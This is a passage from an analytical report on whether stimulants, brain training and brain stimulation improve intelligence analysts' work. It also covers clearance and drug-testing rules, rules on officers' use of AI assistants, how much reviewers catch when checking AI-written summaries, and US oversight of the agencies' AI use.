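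The side effects were mild, but the report understates one. It says that each symptom affected fewer than 8 per cent of the men, while its own list shows that 7 of the 25 felt happy or elated on modafinil, against 2 on the placebo. This was hardly harmful, but it means that some men felt better on a drug that barely improved their performance.

A trial this small can miss a real effect. For a design in which each person takes both the drug and the placebo, the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect is roughly

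n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of people's individual improvements. With 25 people, d has to be about 0.56, which is a moderately large effect. To detect an effect of 0.2, which could still be worth having over a career, the Army would have needed nearly 200 soldiers. The doses were also at the low end of what doctors prescribe. So the trial makes a large benefit from 200 mg of modafinil unlikely on these tests, but a small one remains possible.

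### Who benefits, and who feels the benefit

Several researchers have found that stimulants help weak performers more than strong ones. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* (2025) reports the same pattern in students without ADHD, who gained most when their starting performance was low. In a 2009 experiment that Kelley and colleagues describe, amphetamine salts raised the creativity scores of people who started low and reduced those of people who started high. Agencies select analysts partly for their reasoning ability, so if this pattern is real, analysts are poor candidates for these drugs.

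The pattern may be partly an illusion. Someone who does badly on the placebo day is often just having a bad day and would have scored higher on another day, whatever pill they took. If researchers use placebo scores to identify weak performers, they will attribute that recovery to the drug. Measuring ability with a separate test beforehand avoids this problem. The Army used an abstract reasoning test and got contradictory results, as better reasoners seemed to gain less from the amphetamine salts in marksmanship but more in shifting attention. The soldiers' average reasoning score was well above the norm for their age, which makes them slightly better stand-ins for analysts but left few low scorers to compare.

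Other trials of amphetamine salts in rested students have been no more impressive. In 2017, Cropsey and colleagues tested 32 students on 31 measures of mental performance, and the students did better on the drug than on the placebo on only two of them. At the usual threshold for significance, luck alone would produce one or two such results out of 31. In 2013, Ilieva and colleagues found no overall effect of a higher dose on 46 students. They also found no correlation between how much the students thought they had improved and how much they really had.

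That last result is a reason to discount testimonials. Jean-Paul Sartre said that Corydrane, a mixture of amphetamine and aspirin sold in France until 1971, helped him write. He may have been right, but he could not compare the books he wrote with the ones he would have written without it. An analyst who believes that a pill sharpens her work cannot make that comparison either, and she may also never learn whether her judgements were correct.

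The popularity of these drugs among students is equally weak evidence that they improve thinking. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (2025) puts stimulant use among students at 4 to 8 per cent. It lists heart problems, abuse and psychosis among the reported side effects.

### Chess players who thought for too long

Chess is a better test of complex thought than pressing a button in response to a screen. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017) describes a trial in which 39 male players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and a placebo at different times. They played twenty 15-minute games on each, against a computer program set to their own strength. All three drugs made the players think for longer and lose more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved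 the players' results.

Modafinil and methylphenidate did raise the players' scores when the researchers excluded games lost on time, leaving 2,876 games, and when they adjusted for the length of each game. ECNP, a European society for research on drugs and the brain, emphasized this result most in its press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play*, which reported significant improvements for both drugs.

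Removing the games lost on time is risky because the drugs helped to cause those losses. Suppose a player wins 50 of 100 games on the placebo and 50 of 100 on modafinil. He runs out of time in four of his losses on the placebo and in 12 of his losses on modafinil. Without those games, his win rate is 52 per cent on the placebo and 57 per cent on modafinil, although he won the same number of games on each. Some of the games he lost on time may also have been difficult ones that he would have lost anyway.

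The researchers suggest that the drugs make people more reflective, which helps when there is plenty of time but may do harm when there isn't. That explanation is still plausible, and two other trials in rested people fit it. In one, people on modafinil took longer to complete sentences; in the other, they made fewer errors on the harder versions of a memory task. An analyst with a week to decide whether Varenia will close the Saren Strait might benefit from more reflection. If her paragraph for the morning briefing is due in 20 minutes, it might slow her down too much to finish on time.

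*Doping in chess* (June 2026), a German review, ranks amphetamines as the most effective stimulants for alertness and sustained attention in healthy people, followed by modafinil and methylphenidate. It also reports that high doses of caffeine have comparably strong effects, that all of these stimulants work better on tired people, and that apparent gains in memory very probably result from better concentration. A classical game takes four or five hours, so much of the benefit to a chess player may come from staying fresh until the end, which would again be restoration.

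### The intelligence agencies' own attempt

IARPA, the agency within ODNI that funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a programme called SHARP (Strengthening Human Adaptive Reasoning and Problem-Solving) to study ways of improving rested analysts' reasoning without drugs. Analysts have to draw conclusions from sparse, voluminous or conflicting data, often under stress, and IARPA argued that better reasoning could greatly improve those conclusions. It wanted rigorous tests of methods that might work even for high-performing adults, and acknowledged that earlier research had methodological and practical shortcomings.

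IARPA also pointed out that tests of adaptive reasoning predict performance and productivity well. But raising someone's test score wouldn't necessarily make her better at her job. Similarly, people with large vocabularies tend to write well, but memorising a dictionary page every morning may not improve someone's writing.

SHARP funded a project called INSIGHT at the University of Illinois. Its first trial enrolled 518 healthy young adults, of whom 318 finished. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups for 16 weeks:

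| Group | People who finished | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 59 | 48 sessions of computer games based on memory, planning and switching between tasks |
| Exercise and games | 68 | 28 exercise sessions spread over the 16 weeks and, from the second month, 20 game sessions with fake stimulation |
| Exercise, stimulation and games | 61 | the same, with real tDCS during the games |
| Active control | 66 | 48 sessions of games about finding objects and noticing changes |
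| Passive control | 64 | only the tests before and after |

The fake stimulation lasted 30 seconds at the start and end of a session, enough to produce the same tingling as the real stimulation. People in the second and third groups therefore couldn't easily tell which they were getting, so any difference between those groups should come from the current itself.

By the twentieth session, both exercise groups were better than the games-only group at three of the six games. The exercise group that received real tDCS did better than both other groups at two more. One of these was based on a task in which players follow two streams of items and decide whether each new item matches one from several steps earlier. So exercise, and perhaps tDCS, helped people learn particular games.

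But none of this carried over to reasoning in general. The researchers used 12 other tests to measure four broad abilities: fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory, memory for events, and control of attention and planning. The training groups did no better than the rest on any of the four. On one of the 12 individual tests, the stimulated group beat the people who had done nothing. If no training had worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still have been

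1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

or nearly even.

The trial had weaknesses. Almost four in ten participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. The average age was in the mid-twenties, and a different exercise programme or electrode position might have had a larger effect. But the trial used random assignment, active controls and several tests of each ability, so it is much stronger evidence than the small studies that had raised hopes of a general improvement. The project replaced brain stimulation with mindfulness meditation in its second year and spent the third analysing data, according to the Beckman Institute's *Final year of INSIGHT study focuses on data analysis* (2016).

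Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts, and its partners got a similar result. *No Evidence of Cognitive Improvement following tDCS-enhanced Mindfulness Meditation* (Elkin-Frankston, Lieberman and colleagues, 2018) compared four groups across four laboratories. One group combined tDCS with brain-training games, one combined it with mindfulness, and two did control activities with real or fake stimulation. After four weeks, none of the groups had improved significantly on measures of general intelligence. This is weaker evidence than INSIGHT because it comes from a conference abstract that does not give the number of participants.

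The SHARP research suggests that mental training, such as memory games, makes people much better at the tasks they practice but doesn't strengthen their thinking in general. An analyst with 70 minutes free three times a week would probably benefit more from learning Varenian.

### Commercial brain training

A more recent trial appears to contradict this. *Cognitive Training to Increase Resilience*, by Young, Rule and colleagues, describes a two-year study of two online programmes that enrolled more than 400 National Guard members and their spouses. BrainHQ, from the company Posit Science, provides adaptive exercises in attention, memory and speed. SMART, from the Center for BrainHealth in Dallas, teaches strategies for reasoning and deciding what to pay attention to. Participants trained with each programme for 90 days, in different orders, and some first spent time on a waiting list as a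 comparison.

*Military Medicine* published the results in its September/October 2025 issue. The two programmes worked equally well, their order didn't matter, and people improved more after completing both. The Center for BrainHealth describes the two approaches as synergistic. Posit Science (2026) says that this kind of training is ready for wide use in the military. Curtis (2026) reported the same positive results in a US Army article, *Cognitive Resilience for Optimal Performance*, and called the training an effective tool for building a stronger military.

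Both developers have an interest in the outcome, and at least three of the trial's eight authors work at the Center for BrainHealth. Neither developer's account includes the size of the improvements. With 400 people, a change can be statistically significant but too small for anyone to notice.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem for anyone interested in analysts. The researchers used the BrainHealth Index, which combines 22 assessments. According to *Measuring and increasing the brain health span across adulthood*, these include questionnaires as well as mental tasks, and they feed into three scores: clarity of thought, emotional balance, and connectedness to people and purpose. The Center's summary highlights connectedness as an area of improvement. That could be very valuable to a soldier's family, but a person can feel more connected without reasoning better about mines on a pier.

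People on a waiting list also know that they have not yet done the training, while those who have just spent 90 days on a brain-fitness programme may expect to feel better and answer a questionnaire accordingly. INSIGHT guarded against this by giving one control group a different set of games and asking everyone afterwards how much they thought they had changed.

Greater improvement after two programmes is also weak evidence of synergy, because people who did both trained for 180 days instead of 90. A better comparison would be between 180 days of one programme and 90 days of each. If an exercise programme and a strategy programme produce the same benefit, part of it may come from something they share, such as regular effort or practice with the tests. The trial is some reason for the military to study the programmes further, with an active control group, but very little reason for an intelligence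 agency to expect better analysis.

### Reading the analyst's brain signals

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to use the analyst's brain without enhancing it. In its Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts programme, a person watched small pieces of a satellite picture flash past, several each second, while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity. When people see a rare item they are looking for, the recording tends to show a characteristic wave about a third of a second later. A computer can use this wave to pick out the pieces that deserve a closer look.

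Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a picture of the Varenian coast is divided into 3,000 pieces, 10 of which show mines. Examining every piece for ten seconds would take an analyst more than eight hours. At five pieces a second, she could see them all in ten minutes. If the wave marked 9 of the 10 pieces with mines and 5 per cent of the others, she would then have about 160 pieces to examine, which would take another 27 minutes. The whole search would take about 37 minutes, but she would miss one of the pieces with mines.

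This is triage, with the usual trade-off between missed items and false alarms. The device would speed up her search without affecting her judgement about why the mines were there. Software can now do much of this work without her, as the NGA's millions of daily detections show. Her brain signals would help most where the software is weak, such as with a kind of object it wasn't trained to find.

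### From soldiers to analysts

The volunteers in these trials resemble analysts in different ways. Pilots on a night flight and analysts on a night watch both have to stay alert through uneventful hours, so the results on sleep loss probably carry over well. Students, like analysts, read, remember and write to a deadline, but their examiners know the right answers and nobody is trying to deceive the students. Chess players also think several moves ahead against an opponent, but they can see the whole board, while an analyst has only part of the evidence, some of which Varenia may have fabricated.

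The soldiers were working adults with good reasoning scores, but Kelley and colleagues tested them on shooting, reaction times and short mental exercises. Reacting 30 milliseconds faster doesn't show that someone is better at spotting a fraudulent source. The Army and chess trials also included only men, so they provide no direct evidence about women, who make up a large part of any agency's staff. The Army excluded women because the drugs might affect a very early pregnancy.

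Most of the drug trials also tested single doses or short courses, but an analyst who wanted to be sharper at work would presumably take a drug for months or years. She might then sleep worse, and that might harm her thinking more than the drug helped it. The Army trial could not have detected this because it tested each man for only a few hours after one dose. Kelley and colleagues recommend checking sleep and next-day performance in future.

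An agency could run a much more relevant trial. To detect a small effect, it would need about 200 rested analysts, each taking a drug on some days and a placebo on others. They would check summaries for planted errors, weigh reports from a mix of genuine and fraudulent sources, and give numerical probabilities on open questions. The agency could then compare drug days with placebo days on the errors analysts caught, the time they took, and their Brier scores once the outcomes were known. It should also ask analysts how well they thought they had done, because a drug that raised their confidence more than their accuracy would make their assessments worse. The analysts would have to be able to refuse without harming their careers, and the agency would have to be willing to let them take the drug.

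## Which enhancers and AI tools may officers use?

An American intelligence officer may take a stimulant her doctor has prescribed and use an AI assistant on a network for which her agency has approved it. She could lose her security clearance for taking a colleague's prescription stimulant or typing a secret into a public chatbot. Both limits come from the same guidelines, which apply to everyone with access to classified information. No American agency appears to have published a rule on cognitive enhancers specifically for analysts.

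### Prescribed use and misuse

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets the standards for security clearances. Under the Director's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), adjudicators weigh 13 kinds of concern when they decide whether someone may see classified information.

Guideline H, on drugs, gives two reasons for concern. A drug may impair a person's judgement, and misusing one casts doubt on her willingness to follow other rules. An analyst who buys modafinil online without a prescription can't answer the second concern by showing that her work improved.

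The guideline covers illegal use of controlled substances, including misuse of prescription drugs. It also covers other substances that impair people or that they use "in a manner inconsistent with their intended purpose". For an analyst, this probably works out as follows:

| What she does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Drinks coffee on a night shift | no concern |
| Takes amphetamine salts as her doctor prescribed for ADHD | lawful use |
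| Doubles the prescribed dose before a deadline | misuse |
| Takes a colleague's modafinil | misuse and illegal possession |
| Invents symptoms to get a prescription | misuse and dishonesty |
| Tells her doctor she is healthy and gets modafinil to sharpen her work | unclear |

The last case is unclear because American doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. She would have a valid prescription, but an adjudicator could still ask whether improving a healthy person's work is the drug's intended purpose. She would be wise to ask her security office first.

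Past misuse does not necessarily end a career. Adjudicators can consider how long ago it happened and how rare it was. They can also accept a signed promise to abstain, which acknowledges that any further misuse is grounds for revoking the clearance. They have less discretion with current users. Illegal use while holding a clearance is a separate concern under the guideline, and a 2008 law forbids agency heads to grant or renew a clearance for an addict or an unlawful user of a controlled substance, a ban they cannot waive.

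Adjudicators still apply Guideline H. In September 2025, a judge at the Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals cited it in *PSH-25-0109* (2025), a case that ended in a denial. The case may not have involved a stimulant.

An analyst could face questions for not taking a drug as well as for taking one. The guideline on psychological conditions lists failure to take prescribed medication as a possible concern if the person has a diagnosed condition that may impair their judgement or reliability.

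Travel adds another difficulty, because the guideline on personal conduct covers behaviour that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, including acts that are legal abroad but illegal in the United States. An officer who buys modafinil over the counter in a country that permits this may still have a clearance problem. The guideline also lists acts that are illegal in the other country, so an officer with an American prescription should check whether the drug is legal at her next posting.

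### What the drug tests look for

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides which drugs federal workplace tests cover. The current list, in the *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026), includes amphetamine and methamphetamine but not modafinil or methylphenidate. A laboratory first screens urine for amphetamines with a cutoff of 500 nanograms per millilitre, then runs a confirmatory test with a cutoff of 250.

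An analyst who takes prescribed amphetamine salts may therefore test positive. A physician called a medical review officer checks whether she has a legitimate medical explanation, such as a valid prescription, before reporting the result to her agency. An analyst who takes a colleague's modafinil will pass because modafinil is not on the list of tested drugs, but she has broken the rule just as clearly as someone who takes a colleague's Adderall.

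The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, the NGA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, requires drug testing of civilian staff under its *DoD Civilian Employee Drug-Free Workplace Program* (2012). The Forest Service's *Fentanyl being added to drug-testing panel* (2025) reminds staff that all federal employees must refrain from illegal drug use on and off duty.

### Go-pills for aircrew

Military pilots can get stimulants against fatigue, under much more specific rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025), each service first limits flying and duty hours, gives crews time to sleep and teaches them about sleep loss. If these measures are not enough, or commanders expect that they won't be, a flight surgeon (a doctor trained in aviation medicine) may prescribe a stimulant once the unit commander has authorised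 it. The flight surgeon issues a limited quantity, monitors the pilot and collects any unused pills. Taking the stimulant is voluntary.

All the services allow dextroamphetamine for selected aviators, but only the Air Force also allows modafinil. This is slightly odd, because the American drug regulator warns of a "high potential for abuse and misuse" with dextroamphetamine and gives a milder warning about modafinil. In 2021 the Air Force's major commands limited stimulants to pilots of fighters, bombers and certain reconnaissance aircraft. All the services also allow the sleeping pills temazepam and zolpidem, but bar aviators from flying for a set time after taking them.

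The Congressional Research Service found no Department of Defense-wide policy on when aviators may take these drugs. It also notes that civil aviation rules do not permit airline pilots to use stimulants. A bomber crew halfway through a long mission cannot delay the flight or call another crew, as an airline can. In an intelligence office, as at an airline, a rested colleague can usually take over.

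A small team at a remote base during a crisis might be an exception, but the aviation rules don't cover it. The researchers suggest that Congress ask which lessons from aviation could apply to ships' crews, medical staff and special operations forces, but their examples don't include analysts. An agency may have internal or classified guidance for its analysts, but outsiders can't tell how it handles consent or medical supervision.

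Brain stimulation is even less clearly regulated. Guideline H covers drugs and other substances, not electric currents, so an analyst who uses a tDCS headset at home would probably not violate the guideline, though she would be experimenting on herself without a doctor. At work, a security officer could refuse to let the headset in regardless of its effect on her brain, because agencies generally forbid unapproved electronic devices in rooms where people handle secrets, and many consumer models connect wirelessly to a phone.

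### The French approach

France has rules on specific substances and a public statement of principles. *Instruction N° 744/DEF/DCSSA/AST/TEC relative à l'utilisation de substances modifiant la vigilance* (2008), issued by the armed forces' medical service (Service de santé des armées), regulated the use of drugs that alter alertness in operations. The forces issued another instruction on the subject in 2015.

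The principles come from the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020), which the armed forces ministry requested. The committee counts something as augmentation if it crosses "the body barrier". This includes modafinil, slow-release caffeine and a prosthesis that outperforms a natural limb, but not a virtual reality headset. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a recording of it, was a borderline case that the committee treated as peripheral because it is non-invasive. tDCS would be harder to classify, since only the current enters the body.

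For anything inside the boundary, the committee wants the forces to:

- compare the benefit with that of other solutions;
- research side effects before anyone uses it, and seek reversibility;
- involve military doctors at every stage, including follow-up afterwards;
- tell soldiers about the risks and get their consent, subject to justified exceptions;
- prohibit any cognitive augmentation that would affect a soldier's free will in deciding to fire.

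The French Ministry of the Armed Forces endorsed this approach when it released the opinion in December 2020. The minister described informed consent as the norm and promised always to look for alternatives that stay outside the body. She summed this up as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spiderman's mutation. Bourgois (2021), in *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*, says the opinion made France an avant-garde power on these questions. That seems fair as a description of the public debate, but the opinion is mostly principles, and the everyday rules are in the 2015 instruction.

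The opinion covers the army, navy and air force, and their joint organisations. It applies to soldiers of any speciality, because any of them could end up in combat. It might therefore cover a uniformed French analyst, but it would not cover a civilian doing the same job. France too seems to lack a public rule written for analysts.

### Reasons for restriction

Health is the most obvious reason. Military doctors accept some risk from the drug because a pilot who falls asleep may die that night. An analyst who wants to be sharper every day would take it for much longer and get a smaller benefit. The chance of side effects and dependence would also be greater. The French committee suggests excluding people whom doctors have identified as prone to addiction. An agency could do the same, but applicants would then have a reason to hide their history from its doctors.

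Pressure to take a drug is harder to deal with. Suppose six of the ten people on the Varenia desk start taking modafinil and volunteer for extra shifts. Nobody orders the other four to take it, but their manager compares everyone's output at promotion time. The committee calls this "implicit coercion". To address it, the committee says soldiers with the same qualifications and mission should generally receive the same augmentation unless they are medically unfit or can't tolerate it. That may prevent a split within the unit, but it puts more pressure on anyone who simply doesn't want the drug, because everyone else without a medical excuse is taking it.

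Doctors can come under pressure too. In France the military medical corps both advises commanders on what a mission needs and looks after individual soldiers. An agency doctor would have the same two duties. If the director wants the night watch awake and one officer's heart rate is too high, the doctor has to be free to refuse that officer the pill without explaining the officer's medical history to the director.

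Impaired judgement is another reason, besides the overconfidence that modafinil may cause. The French committee worries about substances that remove a soldier's fear, compassion or doubt, because he might then use too much force. Losing doubt could also impair an analyst's judgement, even though she has no weapon, because doubt is a large part of her job.

Managers may also come to rely on pills instead of letting officers sleep. A Pentagon survey in 2018 found that 64.3 per cent of active-duty servicemembers did not get enough sleep. Roughly a third of American adults fail to meet the same standard. The French committee says that augmentation should not justify longer hours or less rest except in exceptional circumstances. The rule is sensible, but managers who are short of staff will invoke the exception fairly often.

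### The case for relaxing the rules

Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called in 2025 for agencies to improve their analysts' cognitive performance. Agencies could do this without drugs, through better shifts, quieter offices and more sleep. But anyone who shares Gourley's goal can reasonably ask why the government gives amphetamines to pilots of armed aircraft but has no public procedure for tired analysts.

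The best argument for changing the present rules is probably that they encourage secrecy. If some officers already take stimulants without a prescription, they have a strong reason to hide it. Nobody then monitors their health, and a foreign service that finds out can threaten to tell their employer. A supervised programme would bring at least some of them to a doctor. The number would depend on how common secret use is, and there are no public figures on that.

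Another argument is about fairness. ADHD has no sharp boundary, so of two analysts with nearly the same difficulty concentrating, one may be diagnosed and get a prescription while the other risks her career if she borrows a pill. But doctors have to draw a line somewhere, and an analyst near it can ask for an assessment.

These arguments support a narrow exception better than a general one. An agency could allow stimulants for night watches and crises after first trying to rearrange shifts. It could adopt the aviation rules on voluntary use, small quantities and medical monitoring. It should also avoid telling the managers who decide promotions who accepted or refused the drugs. For rested analysts on ordinary days, the trials so far show little benefit to weigh against the risks.

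### Chatbots, approved tools and classified networks

The clearance guidelines date from June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, and contain no rule on chatbots. They probably don't need one to cover the most serious case, which is putting protected information into an unauthorised chatbot. Guideline K, on protected information, lists drafting, editing or storing such information on unauthorised equipment. Guideline M, on information technology, lists unauthorised use of a system and adding software to one when the rules prohibit it.

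Suppose the analyst for Varenia pastes a long report from the dockyard clerk into a chatbot on her phone to shorten it. The supplier's computers now hold a secret that could get the clerk killed. Deleting the conversation may not remove every copy. Paraphrasing the report first would not have helped, because the information would be just as secret.

An approved assistant has its limits as well:

| Tool | Public news article | Secret report |
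|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on her own phone | depends on her agency's rules | forbidden |
| Approved assistant on an unclassified network | allowed | forbidden |
| Approved assistant on a classified network | allowed | allowed, if the network is cleared for it and she needs it for her work |

An agency might restrict officers' use of a public chatbot, even for news articles, because their questions could reveal what they are working on. Searches in the open-source system that intruders broke into could reveal the same thing.

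The need-to-know condition matters more with an assistant than with a filing cabinet. Guideline K also lists inappropriate efforts to obtain information outside a person's "need to know". If the analyst asks the assistant for the clerk's real name, which she doesn't need, she may have broken the rule whether or not it answers. If the assistant includes the name in its reply to an ordinary question, the fault lies mainly with whoever set its permissions, but she should still report it.

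The guidelines are more lenient about computers than about drugs. Under Guideline M, an adjudicator may excuse a misuse that was minor and "done solely in the interest of organizational efficiency and effectiveness". Guideline H, which covers drugs, has no equivalent. An analyst who used an unapproved program to tidy a harmless table can argue that she was trying to work better, but one who took a colleague's pill to finish the same table can't. The difference is defensible because the pill was also illegal, though both analysts had the same motive. The excuse would do little for the analyst who pasted in the clerk's report, because exposing him is not minor.

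Strict rules work better when officers have an approved alternative. An analyst has little reason to use the AI tools on her phone if her classified network has a good assistant, and more if she has waited two years for one to be approved. ODNI is developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the agencies' adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). For individual officers, the most useful result would be a short list of the tools they may use with each kind of material, preferably the same in every agency.

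### Supplying one aid and forbidding another

An agency can supply an aid in one setting and forbid it in another. The Air Force gives modafinil to bomber pilots through flight surgeons but would punish a pilot for buying it online. An agency may run a language model on its classified network and forbid officers to use the same model on their phones. In both cases, the approved version comes with a known supplier, limits on use, a record of who used it, and someone who can withdraw it. Pills bought online might contain other drugs or contaminants, and using the model on a phone sends the analyst's words to a company the agency doesn't control.

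The French idea of the body barrier helps explain why agencies offer analysts AI but apparently not pills. Control doesn't explain the difference, since a doctor could supervise pills. An analyst can log out of an assistant at the end of the day, but a drug and any side effects stay with her after work. An employer therefore needs a much better reason, and freer consent, to put something into her body than to give her a tool to use at work.

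But the body barrier is a poor guide to what affects an analyst's judgement. In an interview with Philosophie Magazine (2021), a member of the French committee said that exoskeletons, wearable frames that help soldiers carry loads, raised no particular ethical problem for now because they resembled other equipment. He added that this could change, especially if they connected to other devices. An AI assistant is also outside the body, but every working day it can influence which explanations an analyst considers, whereas the direct effect of a modafinil tablet mostly wears off within a day or so.

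The French committee recognised in 2020 that digital equipment might alter a soldier's discernment, but left the subject for later. Its chair told a parliamentary hearing in December 2025 that the committee had published seven opinions, including one on fighters' digital environment and one on the armed forces' use of AI. The list in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025) includes no revised opinion on augmentation, although the committee called for periodic reassessment in its first opinion on the subject.

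### Would a faster reviewer catch more mistakes?

If agencies rely on people to check AI, rules that keep those people from thinking faster might weaken the check. We can test this with numbers by assuming that a drug makes an analyst check 10 per cent faster and has no other effect. This assumption is generous, because stimulants made chess players slower in one trial.

In the earlier example, an assistant has written 400 summaries, 20 of them wrong, and the analyst has four hours to check a random 40. On the drug she would check 44. If she notices every error in the summaries she opens, the options compare like this:

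| Arrangement | Summaries checked | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, four hours | 40 | 2.0 |
| The same reviewer, 10% faster | 44 | 2.2 |
| The same reviewer at her usual speed, 24 minutes longer | 44 | 2.2 |
| Two reviewers with separate samples | 80 | 4.0 |

With the drug, the analyst would find one extra error in every five batches. The chance of missing all 20 errors in a batch would fall from about 12 per cent to about 9. But 356 summaries would still go unchecked, down from 360, and the analyst could get the same benefit by staying 24 minutes longer.

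The gain also disappears if speed costs her a little accuracy. With 5 per cent of the summaries wrong,

errors found = summaries checked × 0.05 × share of errors noticed

If she normally notices 80 per cent of the errors, she finds 40 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 1.6. At the faster pace she has to notice at least 73 per cent to find as many. If the drug makes her confident enough to skim, and she notices only 70 per cent, she finds 1.54, which is fewer than before, though she will probably feel productive.

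Supporters of enhancement can reply that small gains add up. An agency with 100 reviewers would check 4,400 summaries in the time it now takes to check 4,000 and find 20 more errors, as if it had hired ten more people. That would be worthwhile if the drug were harmless, but the agency would have to medicate 100 people. The assistant's output can also grow by much more than 10 per cent. If the assistant wrote 800 summaries instead of 400, an analyst on the drug would check 5.5 per cent of them, compared with the 10 per cent she checked before without the drug.

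A ban on stimulants could weaken the check more seriously at night. We supposed earlier that a sleepless analyst notices 50 per cent of errors, or 70 per cent with a pill. At those rates, she would find on average 1.0 errors in her 40 summaries without the pill and 1.4 with it. A rested colleague would find 1.6 without a drug, so the ban would reduce the number of errors found only when no such colleague is available.

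Restrictions on software may affect the quality of checking more than restrictions on drugs do. In the earlier example, a second model flagged 31 suspicious summaries, and the analyst found 12 errors in just over three hours. If her agency forbids her to use a public chatbot as that second model, it protects the clerk but leaves her with only the random sample of 40 to check. The agency could restore most of the lost checking quality by putting an approved checking model on the classified network.

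## Who oversees the agencies' use of AI?

American intelligence agencies do most of the checking of their own AI systems. Inspectors general, committees of Congress and a secret court can examine parts of the work, but they depend heavily on what the agencies show them. In June 2026 President Trump cancelled the government's most detailed limits on AI in national security, and the policy meant to replace them does not appear to be public. Britain and the Netherlands give independent commissioners a larger role. The most public attempt to limit American agencies' use of AI came from an AI supplier, Anthropic, which spent most of 2026 in court over it.

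### Who can inspect what in the United States

Suppose an assistant confuses Captain Orlo of the Varenian navy with Paul Orlo, a shipping clerk in Baltimore. An analyst copies the mistake into an assessment, which now describes an American citizen as part of a foreign navy's plans. Several people and bodies might find the error:

| Who | What they can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyers and privacy officers | the tool and its proposed uses, before officers start | they work for the agency |
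| Inspector general | the agency's records and staff | the president can remove the inspector |
| Intelligence committees of Congress | classified briefings, reports and budgets | they know mainly what agencies tell them |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | applications for surveillance inside the United States, and rules for handling the results | it usually hears only the government's side |
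| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | how counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy | it lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed three members |

An inspector general could probably learn the most about Paul Orlo's case, because he can demand the files and interview the analyst. But the CIA's director can stop an inquiry by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, as long as he explains his reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. The committees can then question the director or threaten his budget, but they are less likely to notice a single false sentence in an assessment.

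The surveillance court would be involved only if an investigator asked to tap Paul Orlo's phone. The application would present the two Orlos as one man, and the judges would have little means of discovering the mistake. Something similar has happened without AI. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications.

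Paul Orlo would have difficulty challenging the assessment in an ordinary court because he is unlikely to find out about it. If he suspects something and sues, the government can ask a judge to dismiss the case by arguing that defending it would reveal state secrets. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, lost a long challenge to NSA surveillance that way, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

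### The American rules in late 2026

President Biden set the earlier policy in October 2024, in a document known as NSM-25. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* calls it by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then. A companion framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or circulating analysis based only on AI output without warning the reader.

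On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the policy with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework and its list. It orders agencies to adopt advanced models faster, use several suppliers, and test the models rigorously. A new policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September. If officials finished it, they don't seem to have published it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the present limits may be secret.

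The intelligence agencies have a directive of their own, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed three days before Biden left office. Trump's ODNI later made technical amendments to it. NSPM-11 doesn't mention the directive, but it requires agencies to bring all their policies into line with it. No revised version of the directive appears to be public. The directive requires agencies to manage risk using the 2024 framework, so at least that part refers to rules that no longer exist.

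A president can't cancel an act of Congress with a memorandum, so the legal duties remain. A copy of the law in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* includes changes that Congress made in December 2025. Together, the three sets of rules require roughly this:

| | ICD 505 (2025) | Act of Congress (as amended 2025) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
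|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | officers must be able to challenge and reject AI findings | no specific step | commanders and agency heads stay accountable |
| Testing | continuous, or at intervals each agency chooses | standards in proportion to risk | rigorous tests, with common methods due by 3 October 2026 |
| Records | regular audits, a register of models, traceable data where practicable | guidelines on what auditors receive | reporting rules, in the policy due by 3 September |
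| Prohibited uses | unlawful discriminatory bias, plus the 2024 list | none listed | censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |

The rule on human review is weaker than officials' speeches suggest. Under ICD 505, officers must be able to reject a machine's finding "when appropriate", but they don't have to open the sources. An analyst who accepted all her assistant's summaries without reading them could still say that she had been able to reject them. Experts were poor at judging machine-written reports in the one experiment that tested them, so the ability to reject a finding offers little protection without time to check it.

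The testing rules have a similar gap. Congress gave machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples of uses that need common standards. These are sensible choices, and easier to score than summaries or draft judgements, but the newer AI assistants mostly summarise and draft. The law's list is not exhaustive, so the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer could add summarising and drafting without going back to Congress.

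ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. The NGA's border around machine-generated products fits this rule. But an agency can leave the label off for operational or security reasons. The directive also mostly exempts free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

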